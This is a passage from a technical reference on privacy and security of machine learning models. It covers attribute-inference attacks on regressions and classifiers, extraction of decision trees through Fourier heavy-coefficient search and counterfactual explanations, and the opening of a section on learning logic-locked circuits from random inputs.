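The result that an attacker's advantage is half the influence applies to an average person and does not account for how the model was made. Most real models are trained on people's records, and they often *overfit*, meaning they make smaller errors on those people than on others. An attacker may therefore learn more about people in the training data than about others. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) studied how overfitting and influence combine in such attacks, mainly for regression models, which predict a number such as a drug dose. They extended this work in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (2020).

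Here the attacker knows the person's true response y, such as the dose a patient actually takes, whereas in the Boolean game the attacker knew the model's output for the person. The model's prediction differs from y by some error. Overfitting helps the attacker because this error is smaller for people in the training data.

### Two baselines

Wu and colleagues compare an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't. Yeom and colleagues always give the attacker the model, and define the attack's advantage as its success rate on people in the training data minus its success rate on people drawn from the whole population.

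Two models, each with 30 fair and independent binary features, show how much the choice matters. The attacker knows y and the other 29 features and tries to infer x_i.

- *A general rule.* Everyone's true response equals xi, and the model has learned f(x) = xi. Two queries reveal xi for anyone, inside or outside the training data. Compared with an attacker who has no model and doesn't know the rule, the advantage is ½. Compared with the same attack on outsiders, it is zero.
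- *Memorized records.* The responses are coin flips unrelated to any feature. The model returns the stored response for each of its 1,000 training records and +1 for every other input. If a training member's response is −1, only the query with the true xi returns −1, so the attacker learns xi. If it is +1, both queries return +1 and the attacker has to guess. The attack is right for ¾ of members and ½ of outsiders, so the advantage is ¼ on either baseline.

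The memorizing model returns −1 on only about 500 of the 2^30 inputs, so xi has an influence of about one in a million over random inputs, and an audit on random inputs would miss the leak. Averaged over the training records, the influence of xi is ½, which is twice the advantage of ¼.

Yeom and colleagues argue that the baselines suit different decisions. Comparing an attacker's success on participants with its success on outsiders measures the risk a patient takes by joining a medical study. Comparing it with the success of an attacker who has no model measures the risk the researcher creates by releasing the result. Staying out of the study doesn't protect a patient from what the general rule reveals.

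Their formal version of the second measure doesn't quite fit this reading, however. It gives the attacker without the model perfect knowledge of the population, including how responses depend on features. This attacker can already deduce xi from y, so the first model has no advantage on this measure either. The second measure can never exceed the first, because a model trained on other people adds nothing to what this attacker knows about an outsider. No attack on outsiders can therefore do better than this attacker does without the model. The second measure captures the risk of releasing a model only if attackers don't already know what the model has learned.

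An attacker can raise the first measure by deliberately guessing wrong about outsiders. Yeom and colleagues accept this oddity because it requires some ability to tell members from outsiders, which is itself a privacy breach called *membership inference*. They prove that any attack on a hidden feature can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage. Someone who has a person's full record removes the feature, runs the original attack to guess it, and answers "member" if the guess is right.

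Limits on membership inference therefore also apply to inferring hidden features. Differential privacy with parameter ε keeps the membership advantage below e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 for ε = 0.1, so it keeps the extra risk that joining a study exposes a person's hidden feature below the same level. It does not similarly limit what an attacker can infer from the general rule the model learns.

### The attack and its advantage

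The attack works like the one on warfarin doses, but with only one feature unknown. The attacker queries the model once for each possible value of that feature and subtracts each prediction from y, which gives the error the model would have made if that value were correct. The attacker then multiplies the likelihood of each error, usually under a normal distribution, by that value's frequency, and guesses the value with the largest product.

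Suppose a patient takes 35 mg a week, and the model predicts 30 mg for gene variant A and 42 mg for variant B. The errors would be 5 mg and −7 mg. If the variants are equally common, the attacker guesses A because its error is smaller. If 70% of patients have B and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 mg, the attacker multiplies each variant's frequency by the likelihood of its error. The products for A and B are in the ratio 0.21 to 0.35, so the attacker guesses B.

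Boolean influence doesn't apply directly to a model that outputs a number, so Yeom and colleagues instead measure how much the prediction changes. In a linear model, switching a binary feature shifts every prediction by the same amount τ, which they call the feature's influence.

Let the errors be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_S on the training data and σ_D in the population. If the two values are equally common, the attacker picks the one whose prediction is closer to y. This guess is wrong only if the error moves y more than halfway, a distance of τ/2, towards the wrong prediction. The attack is therefore right with probability Φ(τ/2σ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Subtracting the success rate on outsiders gives

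advantage = Φ(τ/2σ_S) − Φ(τ/2σ_D).

The table applies the formula to a model whose errors are twice as large in the population as on the training data.

| Influence τ, in units of σ_S | Right for members | Right for outsiders | Advantage over outsiders | Advantage over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 59.9% | 0.093 | 0.191 |
| 2.7 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 0.161 | 0.411 |
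| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.136 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.006 | 0.500 |

With no influence, the predictions are identical and the attacker can only guess. With very large influence, the predictions are so far apart that even the model's larger errors on outsiders rarely cause confusion. Members' extra risk peaks in between, where τ is large compared with the model's errors on members but not with its errors on everyone else. This is what Yeom and colleagues mean by saying that influence and overfitting must be "in balance". The peak is at τ = 2σ_S for a barely overfitted model, and at about 4.3σ_S for one whose errors are ten times as large outside the training data.

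The advantage over outsiders vanishes at high influence because the attack then works on everybody, including outsiders. The last column uses the Boolean game's baseline, and its values keep rising towards ½, much as the Boolean advantage rises with influence.

More overfitting always increases the members' extra risk if τ stays fixed. As σ_S goes to zero and σ_D to infinity, the advantage approaches ½, or 1 − 1/m for a feature with m equally common values.

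### Tests on warfarin and film ratings

Yeom and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of records. The first covered 4,819 warfarin patients, and the attacker tried to infer each patient's variant of one of two genes. The second covered 2,416 Netflix users who had rated one film. The model predicted that rating from features showing whether the user had rated each of 17,769 other titles.

They trained decision trees and ridge regressions (linear regressions that penalize large coefficients) and varied the amount of overfitting. They estimated σ_S from the errors on the training data and σ_D by predicting each record with a model trained on all the others. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

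On the warfarin data, the advantage over outsiders grew as the models overfitted more, as the formula predicts. On the Netflix data, no attack could effectively infer whether a user had rated a given film. With so many features, each one probably had little influence, but Yeom and colleagues couldn't control influence and overfitting separately on these data. The experiments therefore don't test the predicted peak in influence.

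The errors weren't normally distributed either. On the training data, their distribution had a much higher peak at zero than a normal curve, especially for overfitted trees, which reproduce many training responses exactly. For one overfitted ridge regression, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.28 on the training data and 0.89 on other data. The formula would limit the advantage to 0.25 for that pair, but this limit is only as accurate as the normal approximation.

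A different attack had a higher advantage than the direct one on the warfarin data. It fills in the missing value with each possibility, runs a membership test on each completed record, and returns the most common of the values that pass. If none passes, it gives no answer, which counts as wrong. Records from outside the training data should fail the test more often, so some of the higher advantage may come from doing worse on those records.

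### Whether classifiers leak in the same way

Later tests on classifiers gave very different results, perhaps because a class label carries less information than a regression response. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, attacked neural networks trained on location check-ins, shopping records and images. They hid the features that were most informative about the class, since these should have the most influence. In the check-in and shopping data, the attacker had to recover 15 binary features at once, and the advantage over outsiders never exceeded 0.007. Hiding a single feature instead gave only slightly better results, and more overfitting didn't help.

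The attacks failed because they relied on membership tests that couldn't distinguish a training record from its close neighbours. When fewer than five binary features differed, one test ranked a random training record above a random altered one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In terms of influence, changing a few of a training record's features hardly changed the classifier's output.

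Getting close to the hidden values was easier than recovering them exactly. When Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it got at least 8 of the 15 features right, the advantage reached 0.16. The advantage also rose with overfitting, from 0.026 to 0.118 on one set of shopping records.

Zhao and colleagues describe their baseline as inference from the population without the model, but their formal definition, which follows Yeom and colleagues, gives the attacker the model in both cases. An advantage near zero therefore means that these classifiers revealed little more about members than about outsiders, though they could still have revealed a great deal about both.

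### The dispute over imputation

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) directly compares attacks that query the hidden model with imputation, which does not use it. In imputation, an attacker collects other people's complete records and trains a network to predict the hidden feature from the other features. If this works as well as querying the model, the attack shows only that the features are correlated.

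Many attacks failed this comparison. Always guessing the majority ethnicity for hospital patients in Texas was right 72% of the time. Three attacks that queried the model but ignored correlations between the features were right 58% to 64% of the time. An attack that combined queries with imputation was right 74% of the time, close to the result for imputation alone.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attacker infers rare values, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The table shows the share of picks that were correct. Both attackers with access to the model also used imputation.

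| Other records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With chosen queries | With access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records knew the population well enough that querying the model added nothing. With only 50 records, queries partly made up for the missing data, although in most tests with few records the gain was within the margin of error. Access to the model's internals helped much more, because some of the network's neurons were correlated with ethnicity.

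Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk from such inferences was the same for people inside and outside the training data, so on the baseline of Yeom and colleagues there would be almost no leak. They don't conclude that the inferences are harmless, because an attacker who learns from the model how ethnicity relates to hospital records can still use that knowledge against individuals. Neither training with differential privacy nor removing the most exposed records substantially reduced this risk.

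*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) had reported shortly before that attacks on classifiers clearly beat guessing without the model. But its baselines used at most the frequency of each value, not correlations with other features. Jayaraman and Evans reimplemented one of the paper's attacks, and in three of four tests it did worse than always guessing the most common value.

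The other attack, which needs only the model's labels, combines influence with imputation. The attacker queries the model with every value of the hidden feature for many people and selects those for whom exactly one value gives the true label. For a binary feature and a yes/no model, these are the people for whom flipping the feature changes the output. Their records, with the inferred values as labels, serve as the training examples that an imputer would otherwise have to collect. The attacker trains a second model on them and uses it to predict the feature for everyone else.

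Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) reply more directly in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, arguing that averages hide groups on which the attacks work well. They built training sets with different degrees of correlation between the hidden feature and the response. Stronger correlation made the query attacks more successful but didn't help imputation in the same way. This comparison favours the query attacks, because the imputer's records came from the original population and lacked the stronger correlation. Kabir and colleagues consider such a mismatch realistic, and the two sides disagree mainly about how good an attacker's other data would be.

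In another test, they made the correlation stronger among women and weaker among men, or the reverse, and the attacks did better on whichever group had the stronger correlation. An attacker can find such groups with queries alone, by changing only the hidden feature for each person and recording how much the model's confidence changes. A large typical change in a group suggests a strong correlation. This measure is a graded version of influence, computed on real people instead of random inputs. Kabir and colleagues report that attacks aimed at the exposed groups were much more accurate than untargeted ones and needed far fewer queries.

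### Influence in recent work

Recent work still treats influence as a factor in attacks that vary a single input. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it with correlation and overfitting as a cause of successful attribute inference. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), on profiling people from audio recordings with language-model agents, still presents trying every candidate value as the representative attack.

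Some defences reduce a feature's influence near a person's record, which may hide the feature's value. The smoothing method of Jin and colleagues does this when the model answers a query. But training a model to be insensitive around its training records can reveal whose records were used. Yeom and colleagues trained face classifiers to keep the same answer under small changes to the input, then measured how far each image was from a change of answer. These distances showed whether an image was in the training set with up to 90% accuracy.

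*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) defends against attribute inference without using influence, by applying differential privacy only to chosen features. It proves that those features get the same protection against attribute inference as they would under ordinary differential privacy with the same parameter.

Influence has no clear meaning when the hidden attribute isn't one of the model's inputs. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts eye colour from profile pictures and also encodes ethnicity. The attacker trains a classifier to predict ethnicity from the network's internal representations of pictures. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* likewise treats attribute inference as ordinary supervised learning on representations.

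Explanations of a model's decisions can give outsiders similar access. *SoK* describes experiments by Duddu and Boutet in which attacks that used only explanations beat attacks that used only predictions, across four datasets and four families of models. Adding predictions to the explanations didn't consistently help and sometimes made the attack worse.

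## Extracting decision trees with chosen queries

The attacks so far used a model to learn about a person, but in *model extraction* the attacker wants the model itself. A competitor who rebuilds a bank's classifier from its answers no longer has to pay the bank for answers, and can study the copy without sending more queries.

The copy can be exact or approximate. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) calls an extraction *functionally equivalent* if the copy agrees with the hidden model on every possible input, even if its internal form differs. The usual measure of an approximate copy is *fidelity*, the share of inputs in some dataset on which it agrees with the model.

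Model extraction is a learning problem. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) observe that an attacker can submit any input, however unrealistic, and get an answer, which is the same access that learning from chosen queries assumes. Algorithms for learning from chosen queries can therefore also be used as attacks. They have legitimate uses too, such as drug discovery, the application Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019) consider in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, where a query means making a compound and testing it in the laboratory.

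### The spectrum of a decision tree

A decision tree checks one feature, then another that may depend on the first answer, and so on until it reaches a *leaf*, which gives the output. Its *depth* d is the largest number of features it checks for any input, and its *size* s is the number of leaves.

Suppose a bank records 100 yes/no features, with +1 for yes. Its tree first checks x1, whether the applicant has a job. If so, the tree returns x2, whether the applicant has a clean repayment record. If not, it returns x3, whether the applicant has savings. This tree has depth 2 and four leaves, and it ignores the other 97 features. As a polynomial it is

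f(x) = ½(1+x1)·x2 + ½(1−x1)·x3 = ½·x2 + ½·x3 + ½·x1x2 − ½·x1x3.

Any tree has a similar formula. The product (1+x1)/2 · (1+x2)/2 equals 1 for applicants who reach the leaf "job, clean record" and 0 for everyone else. Each leaf has such an indicator, and f is the sum of the indicators multiplied by the leaves' outputs. Expanding the indicator of a leaf at depth k gives 2^k parities, each with a coefficient of ±2^(−k). Several facts follow from this:

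- No parity involves more than d features, so f has degree at most d.
- There are at most 2^d leaves with at most 2^d parities each, so at most 4^d coefficients are nonzero.
- The absolute values of one leaf's coefficients sum to 1, so those of the whole tree sum to at most s.
- We can also write f as 1 minus twice the indicators of the leaves with output −1. Every coefficient is therefore a whole multiple of 2^(1−d), and the nonzero ones can't be arbitrarily small.

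The bank's tree has four nonzero coefficients, below the bound of 16, and their absolute values sum to 2, below the bound of 4. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives a slightly finer bound of s·2^d + 1 on the number of nonzero coefficients.

Total influence is also at most d, since it never exceeds the degree. More directly, flipping a feature that the tree didn't check for a given applicant can't change that applicant's result, so at most d flips can change it.

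### Every shallow tree has an influential input

A bound on total influence doesn't prevent every single influence from being tiny. For trees, a theorem does. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, proved that

Var(f) ≤ Σ δ_i·Inf_i(f),

where δ_i is the probability that the tree checks feature i on a random input. The variance is 4·Pr[f = +1]·Pr[f = −1], which is 1 for a balanced function. The bank's tree always checks x1 and checks x2 and x3 half the time each. All three have influence ½, so the right-hand side is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, and the two sides are equal.

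The proof compares two independent random inputs x and y. We run the tree on x, note which features it checks, and build a hybrid input that takes those features from x and the rest from y. The tree follows the same path on the hybrid as on x, so it gives the same output. We then switch the checked features to their values in y, one at a time and in the order the tree checked them, until the hybrid becomes y. If f(x) and f(y) differ, at least one switch must have changed the output. The tree chooses each feature based only on the values of earlier features, which the hybrid no longer takes from x, so at each switch the hybrid is still a uniformly random input. Replacing feature i by a fresh coin flip changes the output with probability ½·Inf_i, since the new value equals the old one half of the time. Adding up the switches gives Pr[f(x) ≠ f(y)] ≤ ½·Σ δ_i·Inf_i. The left-hand side is half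 the variance, so doubling both sides gives the inequality.

The δ_i sum to the average number of features the tree checks, which is at most d, so some feature of a balanced tree has an influence of at least 1/d. The average is also at most log2(s), so a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves has a feature with an influence of at least 0.1, however deep it is. The best earlier bound for balanced functions of depth d was on the order of d/2^d. The theorem also holds for biased features if they are independent and influence is defined by redrawing a feature instead of flipping it.

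The inequality also gives a quick test of whether a balanced hidden model could be a shallow tree. For example, if no feature has an influence above 0.05, any tree that computes the model must check at least 20 features on average.

A similar theorem appeared in November 2026 for models that return a score instead of yes or no. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that any polynomial of degree d whose values stay between −1 and +1 has an input of influence at least c·Var^(5/2)/d^6, for some constant c. Influence here is the average squared change in the score. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turturean found the proof with an AI research system and an unreleased Anthropic model. For yes/no functions, a bound of this kind already followed from the tree inequality, because every Boolean function of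 low degree has a fairly shallow tree. The theorem's main application is to quantum algorithms, and it can't be used to calculate figures for a particular model without a value for c.

An attacker can rebuild a tree from the top by estimating each feature's influence, splitting on the most influential feature, and repeating on each piece. A split fixes the chosen feature to each of its values, and it lowers the average total influence of the pieces by exactly that feature's influence. The total starts at no more than d and falls by at least ε/d per level while the average variance of the pieces is above ε, so the process ends within d²/ε levels. That still allows up to 2^(d²/ε) leaves, so the copy may be far larger than the original. Searching for the coefficients directly gives a much better guarantee.

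### Heavy-coefficient search

Kushilevitz and Mansour built on earlier work by Goldreich and Levin to create a search that finds every coefficient whose absolute value is at least some threshold θ. Servedio describes it as branching and pruning. The search groups the sets S by which of the first r features they contain, with one group for each subset T of those features. The *weight* of a group is the sum of its squared coefficients.

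The attacker can measure a group's weight without knowing any of its coefficients:

1. Draw random values z for the features after the first r.
2. Draw two independent sets of values, y and y', for the first r features.
3. Query the model on (y, z) and on (y', z).
4. Multiply the two answers together, then multiply by the parities y^T and y'^T.

The average of this product over many pairs is the group's weight. For a fixed z, the model is a function of only the first r features, and its coefficient on T is the average of f(y, z)·y^T over y. Since y and y' are independent, the product of the two answers and the two parities averages to the square of that coefficient. The coefficient is a function of z whose Fourier coefficients are the group's members, so by Parseval's identity the average of its square over z is the group's weight.

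The attack needs chosen queries at step 3, because two random examples almost never agree on all of z.

The search starts with a single group that contains every set and has weight 1. It splits each group according to whether the sets contain the next feature, measures the weight of both halves, and discards any half with weight below θ², which is too light to contain a coefficient of size θ. The groups are disjoint and their weights sum to at most 1, so at most 1/θ² of them can have weight θ² or more. The number of groups kept therefore stays bounded, even though the number of sets doubles with every feature.

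For the bank's tree, the search goes as follows.

| Features considered | Groups kept, with their weights | Groups discarded |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | without x1: ½; with x1: ½ | none |
| x1, x2 | neither: ¼; x2 only: ¼; x1 only: ¼; both: ¼ | none |
| x1, x2, x3 | {3}, {2}, {1,3}, {1,2}: ¼ each | {}, {2,3}, {1}, {1,2,3} |
| x1 to x100 | the same four sets: ¼ each | every set containing any of x4 to x100 |

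We can check the first row by hand. For the group of sets that contain x1, T = {1}, and the two queries share x2 and x3 but have independent values of x1. If x2 and x3 differ, both answers equal x1 or both equal −x1, so multiplying the answers by both values of x1 always gives +1. If x2 and x3 are equal, the two answers are the same, and the product averages to zero. Each case occurs half the time, so the weight is ½.

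At the end, the attacker has four sets, each with a squared coefficient of ¼. About 40 random examples are enough to find the signs of the four coefficients with 95% confidence. The result is the polynomial above, which is the bank's rule because it equals x2 when x1 = +1 and x3 when x1 = −1.

An attacker who knows only that the depth is at most 2 can calculate in advance how many queries are needed. All nonzero coefficients are at least ½ in size, so every group has a weight of either zero or at least ¼, and an estimate with error below 1/8 is enough to tell which. At most four groups survive each stage, so the 100 features require at most 800 measurements. One batch of pairs can serve all the groups at a stage, because only the parities in step 4 change. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,328 pairs per stage keep the chance of any mistake below 5%. The total is about 266,000 queries, which would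 cost about $133 at the $0.0005 per query that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for Microsoft's service in 2019.

### How the cost grows

For larger trees, the threshold θ affects the number of queries most. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the simple search takes on the order of n/θ^6 queries if the attacker measures every group separately, and n/θ^4 if the groups share their pairs. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) cites a version by Bshouty and colleagues that needs only about n/θ^2.

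An exact copy of a tree of depth d requires θ = 2^(1−d), so the number of queries the better version needs grows as n·4^d. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon reduce the role of n. Their method assigns the n features at random to 8·4^d bins and gives all the features in a bin the same value in each query. Because a tree of depth d uses fewer than 2^d features, the relevant ones probably all land in different bins. The attacker can then learn the tree as a function of the bins and find each relevant feature within its bin by repeated halving, which takes about log2(n) queries per feature. The total is about 4^d + 2^d·log n queries, ignoring factors polynomial in d. Any method needs at least on the order of 2^d·log n queries, because there are roughly n^(2^d) trees of depth d and each answer gives at most one bit.

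For deep trees with few leaves, 4^d is too large, so the attacker can instead use the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is at most s. Dropping every coefficient with absolute value below ε/s removes a squared weight of at most (ε/s)·s = ε. At most s²/ε coefficients remain, and the sign of the polynomial they form agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Kushilevitz and Mansour thus showed that chosen queries suffice to learn any tree in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

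A polynomial number of queries can still be large. For a 50-leaf tree on 100 features and an error of 5%, the threshold is 0.001, and n/θ² is 100 million queries even before the logarithmic factor. The 5% is also measured over uniformly random inputs. Unless the copy is exact, real applicants could be concentrated among the inputs on which it is wrong.

The copy is also a polynomial, not a tree. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) cites a method that produces a tree in time n^(O(log log n)), slightly more than polynomial, when the hidden tree's size is polynomial in n and the allowed error is constant.

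### What a restricted interface protects

A model's owner might respond by refusing chosen queries, and parities show how much this can achieve. A tree with 1,024 leaves can compute the parity of any ten features. With chosen queries, heavy-coefficient search finds that parity easily because its only nonzero coefficient has size 1.

If the owner publishes only averages over random examples, the same tree becomes very hard to find. There are 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten features out of 100. By the earlier argument from Parseval's identity, a correlation query with tolerance 0.01 may rule out only 10,000 of them, so the attacker could need 1.7 billion queries.

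But the protection disappears if the attacker can choose the inputs that go into the average. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* shows that heavy-coefficient search works with such averages, since a group's weight is an average over pairs of queries. A list of influences can also reveal the whole model. For a parity, each feature's influence is either 1 or 0, so 100 published influences show exactly which features the parity uses, even if they are rounded to the nearest half.

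Releasing individual random examples protects a model less than releasing averages over them, because linear algebra recovers a parity from about 110 correct examples. But Servedio reports no polynomial-time method for learning small trees in general from random examples alone. These trees include juntas on about log2(n) features, which are already hard to learn from such examples. The owner's protection then depends on the attacker having limited computing time and on nobody discovering a better algorithm.

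If 10% of the labels are wrong, learning parities from random examples is believed to be hard, but it stays easy with chosen queries. The attacker queries a random input, queries it again with feature i flipped, and checks whether the answer changed. This comparison is correct when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. Taking the majority over 38 random inputs, with all 100 flips of each, recovers the parity with 95% confidence from about 3,800 queries. Heavy-coefficient search also still works, since independent errors at rate η only multiply the group weights by (1−2η)², or 0.64 here.

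Chandrasekaran and colleagues found much the same in experiments on *halfspaces*, classifiers that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Extracting most of them cost $0.09 in queries to Amazon's service. When the service changed answers at random with a small constant probability, the cost rose about 40 times, to $3.65, which is still too little to be much of a deterrent.

Rejecting unrealistic inputs may not protect a tree either. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) gives an algorithm that learns trees under the uniform distribution from random examples and queries that each differ from one of those examples in only O(log n) features.

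### Attacks that use more than yes/no answers

Practical attacks on trees often need far fewer queries because commercial services return more than one bit per query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Google and Microsoft as returning an identifier for the leaf that an input reached. Tramèr and colleagues used such extra outputs in 2016 in the first practical extraction attacks.

With yes/no features, a leaf identifier lets the attacker detect which features the tree checked, because flipping a feature leads to a different leaf exactly when the tree checked it. The attacker therefore flips each of the n features once and learns the complete path to the current leaf. The flips also lead to new leaves, from which the attacker repeats the process. This recovers a whole tree with s leaves in at most s·(n+1) queries.

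Khouna and colleagues study another kind of answer, the *counterfactual explanation*. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, it may tell the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Their attack assumes that the explanation is always the nearest input with a different output, and that the attacker can restrict the search to a chosen region. The attack first queries the centre of the input space. In their example with two numerical features between 0 and 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attack splits the space there and repeats the procedure in each part. If a region has no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same output, so the attack makes it a leaf. The final copy is functionally equivalent to the hidden model. The attack also works on random forests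 and other combinations of trees, because a single tree can represent any of them.

If feature i has t_i thresholds, they divide the space into Π(t_i + 1) cells, and the attack needs at most twice that number of queries, minus one. Khouna and colleagues compare this with the 2k + 1 queries needed by an attacker who already knows the model and only has to confirm it, where k is the total number of thresholds. With ten thresholds on each of two features, the attack needs at most 241 queries and confirmation takes 41, a ratio of about 6. With ten yes/no features, the numbers are 2,047 and 21, a ratio of about 97. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio.

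The table compares the attacks on the bank's tree, with its 100 features.

| What each query returns | Method | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Heavy-coefficient search, simple version | about 266,000 |
| Yes or no | Finding relevant features by halving, then tabulating | a few hundred |
| Yes or no, and a leaf identifier | Flipping one feature at a time | at most 404 |
| Nearest input with a different output | Attack by Khouna and colleagues | at most 15 |

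On such a small tree, heavy-coefficient search is by far the worst choice. Its advantage is a guarantee for larger trees when the model returns only yes or no. Tabulating takes 2^k queries for k relevant features, and the counterfactual attack's bound also grows exponentially with the number of features. For a 50-leaf tree that checks 49 different yes/no features, both come to around 10^15 queries, compared with about 100 million for a 95% accurate Fourier copy. The counterfactual attack may do much better than its worst case, and it handles numerical features directly.

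The Fourier bound also helps show that a model is not a small tree. Since the squared coefficients sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to at most s, every tree with s leaves has a coefficient of size at least 1/s. If a search with θ = 0.01 finds nothing, no tree with 100 leaves or fewer computes the model. The product of 50 ANDs from the beginning of this reference has only coefficients of size 2^(−50), so any tree that computes it has at least 2^50 leaves.

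A lack of heavy coefficients defeats heavy-coefficient search, but other attacks may still succeed. For example, an attacker who knows the general form of the product of ANDs, but not how its inputs are paired, can set two inputs to true and all the others to false. The output differs from the all-false output exactly when those two inputs form a pair, so testing all 4,950 possible pairs recovers the function.

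### Would low influence be enough?

Heavy-coefficient search works on any model, tree or not, in which a few coefficients hold nearly all the squared weight. A test for this property that doesn't require finding the coefficients first would be useful. Total influence is a natural candidate because it is a single number that an outsider can estimate.

Friedgut and Kalai conjectured in 1996 that low total influence is sufficient. Their conjecture uses the entropy of the squared coefficients,

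H(f) = Σ f̂(S)²·log2(1/f̂(S)²),

which measures how widely the weight is spread. If the weight is divided equally among 2^k sets, the entropy is k bits. The *Fourier entropy-influence conjecture* asserts that H(f) is at most a constant times the total influence, with the same constant for every Boolean function. The bank's tree has an entropy of 2 bits and a total influence of 3/2. The product of 50 ANDs has an entropy of 100 bits, but its total influence is also high, at 50.

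*Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) explains how the entropy H limits the number of important coefficients. Coefficients whose squares are below 2^(−H/ε) each contribute more than H/ε bits per unit of weight, so their total weight is at most ε. At most 2^(H/ε) coefficients remain. Under the conjecture, a model with total influence I would have at most 2^(O(I/ε)) important coefficients, regardless of its number of inputs. The estimate can be very loose. For the bank's tree with ε = 0.1, it is 2^20, or about a million, but the true number is four.

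The entropy-influence conjecture isn't needed for trees, because their entropy is at most 2·log2(s). It matters more for *DNF formulas*, which return yes if at least one of t conditions holds, where each condition is an AND of features or their negations. A bank that approves anyone who meets one of 20 sets of criteria uses such a formula. Every tree with s leaves is a DNF formula with at most s conditions, but a short DNF formula may need a huge tree and can have exponentially many nonzero coefficients. *Mansour's conjecture*, from 1995, is that t^(O(log(1/ε))) coefficients always hold all but ε of the weight. Since the total influence of a DNF formula is O(log t), the entropy-influence conjecture would give a bound of t^(O(1/ε)), which is also polynomial in t for any fixed ε but grows faster as ε shrinks.

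An attacker who knows that the hidden model is exactly a short DNF formula gains little from either conjecture. Servedio describes an algorithm by Jackson that already learns such formulas from chosen queries in polynomial time. It combines heavy-coefficient search with *boosting*, which merges many weak predictors into an accurate one. Mansour's conjecture would extend this result to models that a short DNF formula only approximates, a weaker condition that real classifiers are more likely to meet. The attacker could then find a copy almost as accurate as the best short formula, in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy.

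As of December 2026, both conjectures are open. Paraashar and Saurabh list many special cases in which the entropy-influence conjecture holds, including symmetric functions, random DNF formulas and, in a recent preprint by Shmalo, all halfspaces. They also cite a weaker bound that holds for every Boolean function, in which |S|·log(|S|+1) replaces the set size |S| in the formula for total influence. *On the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture for Boolean Plateaued Functions* (2026) proves the conjecture for functions whose nonzero coefficients all have the same size, such as the bank's tree and the product of ANDs, and shows that the smallest constant that works for them is 4. A construction by Hod shows that a constant for all functions would have to exceed 6.45.

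## Approximating locked circuits from random inputs

Companies that design chips usually send the complete design to an outside factory, or *foundry*, which could copy it or make extra chips to sell. *Threats on Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2019) traces the main countermeasure, *logic locking*, to 2008. The designer adds inputs, called key bits, and the chip works correctly only when these bits hold a secret key. The designer loads the key into tamper-proof memory after manufacture, so the foundry never sees it.

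The simplest lock places an XOR gate on an internal wire. The gate inverts the signal if its key bit is 1 and passes it unchanged if the bit is 0. Other wires get XNOR gates, which do the opposite, so the type of gate should not reveal the correct key bit. With 64 such gates, the foundry's design could represent 2^64 different circuits.

*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) restates the usual threat model, in which the attacker has the locked design and a working chip. *Sensitivity Analysis of Locked Circuits* (Sweeney, Heule and Pileggi, 2020) adds that a chip's test mode lets the attacker set and read its internal memory, so the logic between the memory cells behaves as a plain function from bits to bits. We can treat the working chip as the hidden model f and consider one output bit at a time.

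An attacker can ignore the locked design and learn f from the chip alone. With the right key loaded, the key gates don't change f, so its Fourier coefficients and influences stay the same. If f is easy to learn from its inputs and outputs, no lock can prevent an attacker from learning it.

### The low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, gave a way to do this with random examples only:

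1. Choose a degree m and collect N random examples.
2. For every set S of at most m inputs, average f(x)·x^S over the examples. Call the result a_S.
3. Add up the terms to get the polynomial g(x) = Σ a_S·x^S.
4. Predict that f(x) is the sign of g(x).

Wherever the prediction is wrong, g(x) is zero or has the opposite sign to f(x), so (f(x) − g(x))² is at least 1. The share of wrong predictions is therefore at most the average of (f(x) − g(x))². By Parseval's identity,

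Pr[sign(g(x)) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Σ (a_S − f̂(S))² + Σ f̂(S)²,

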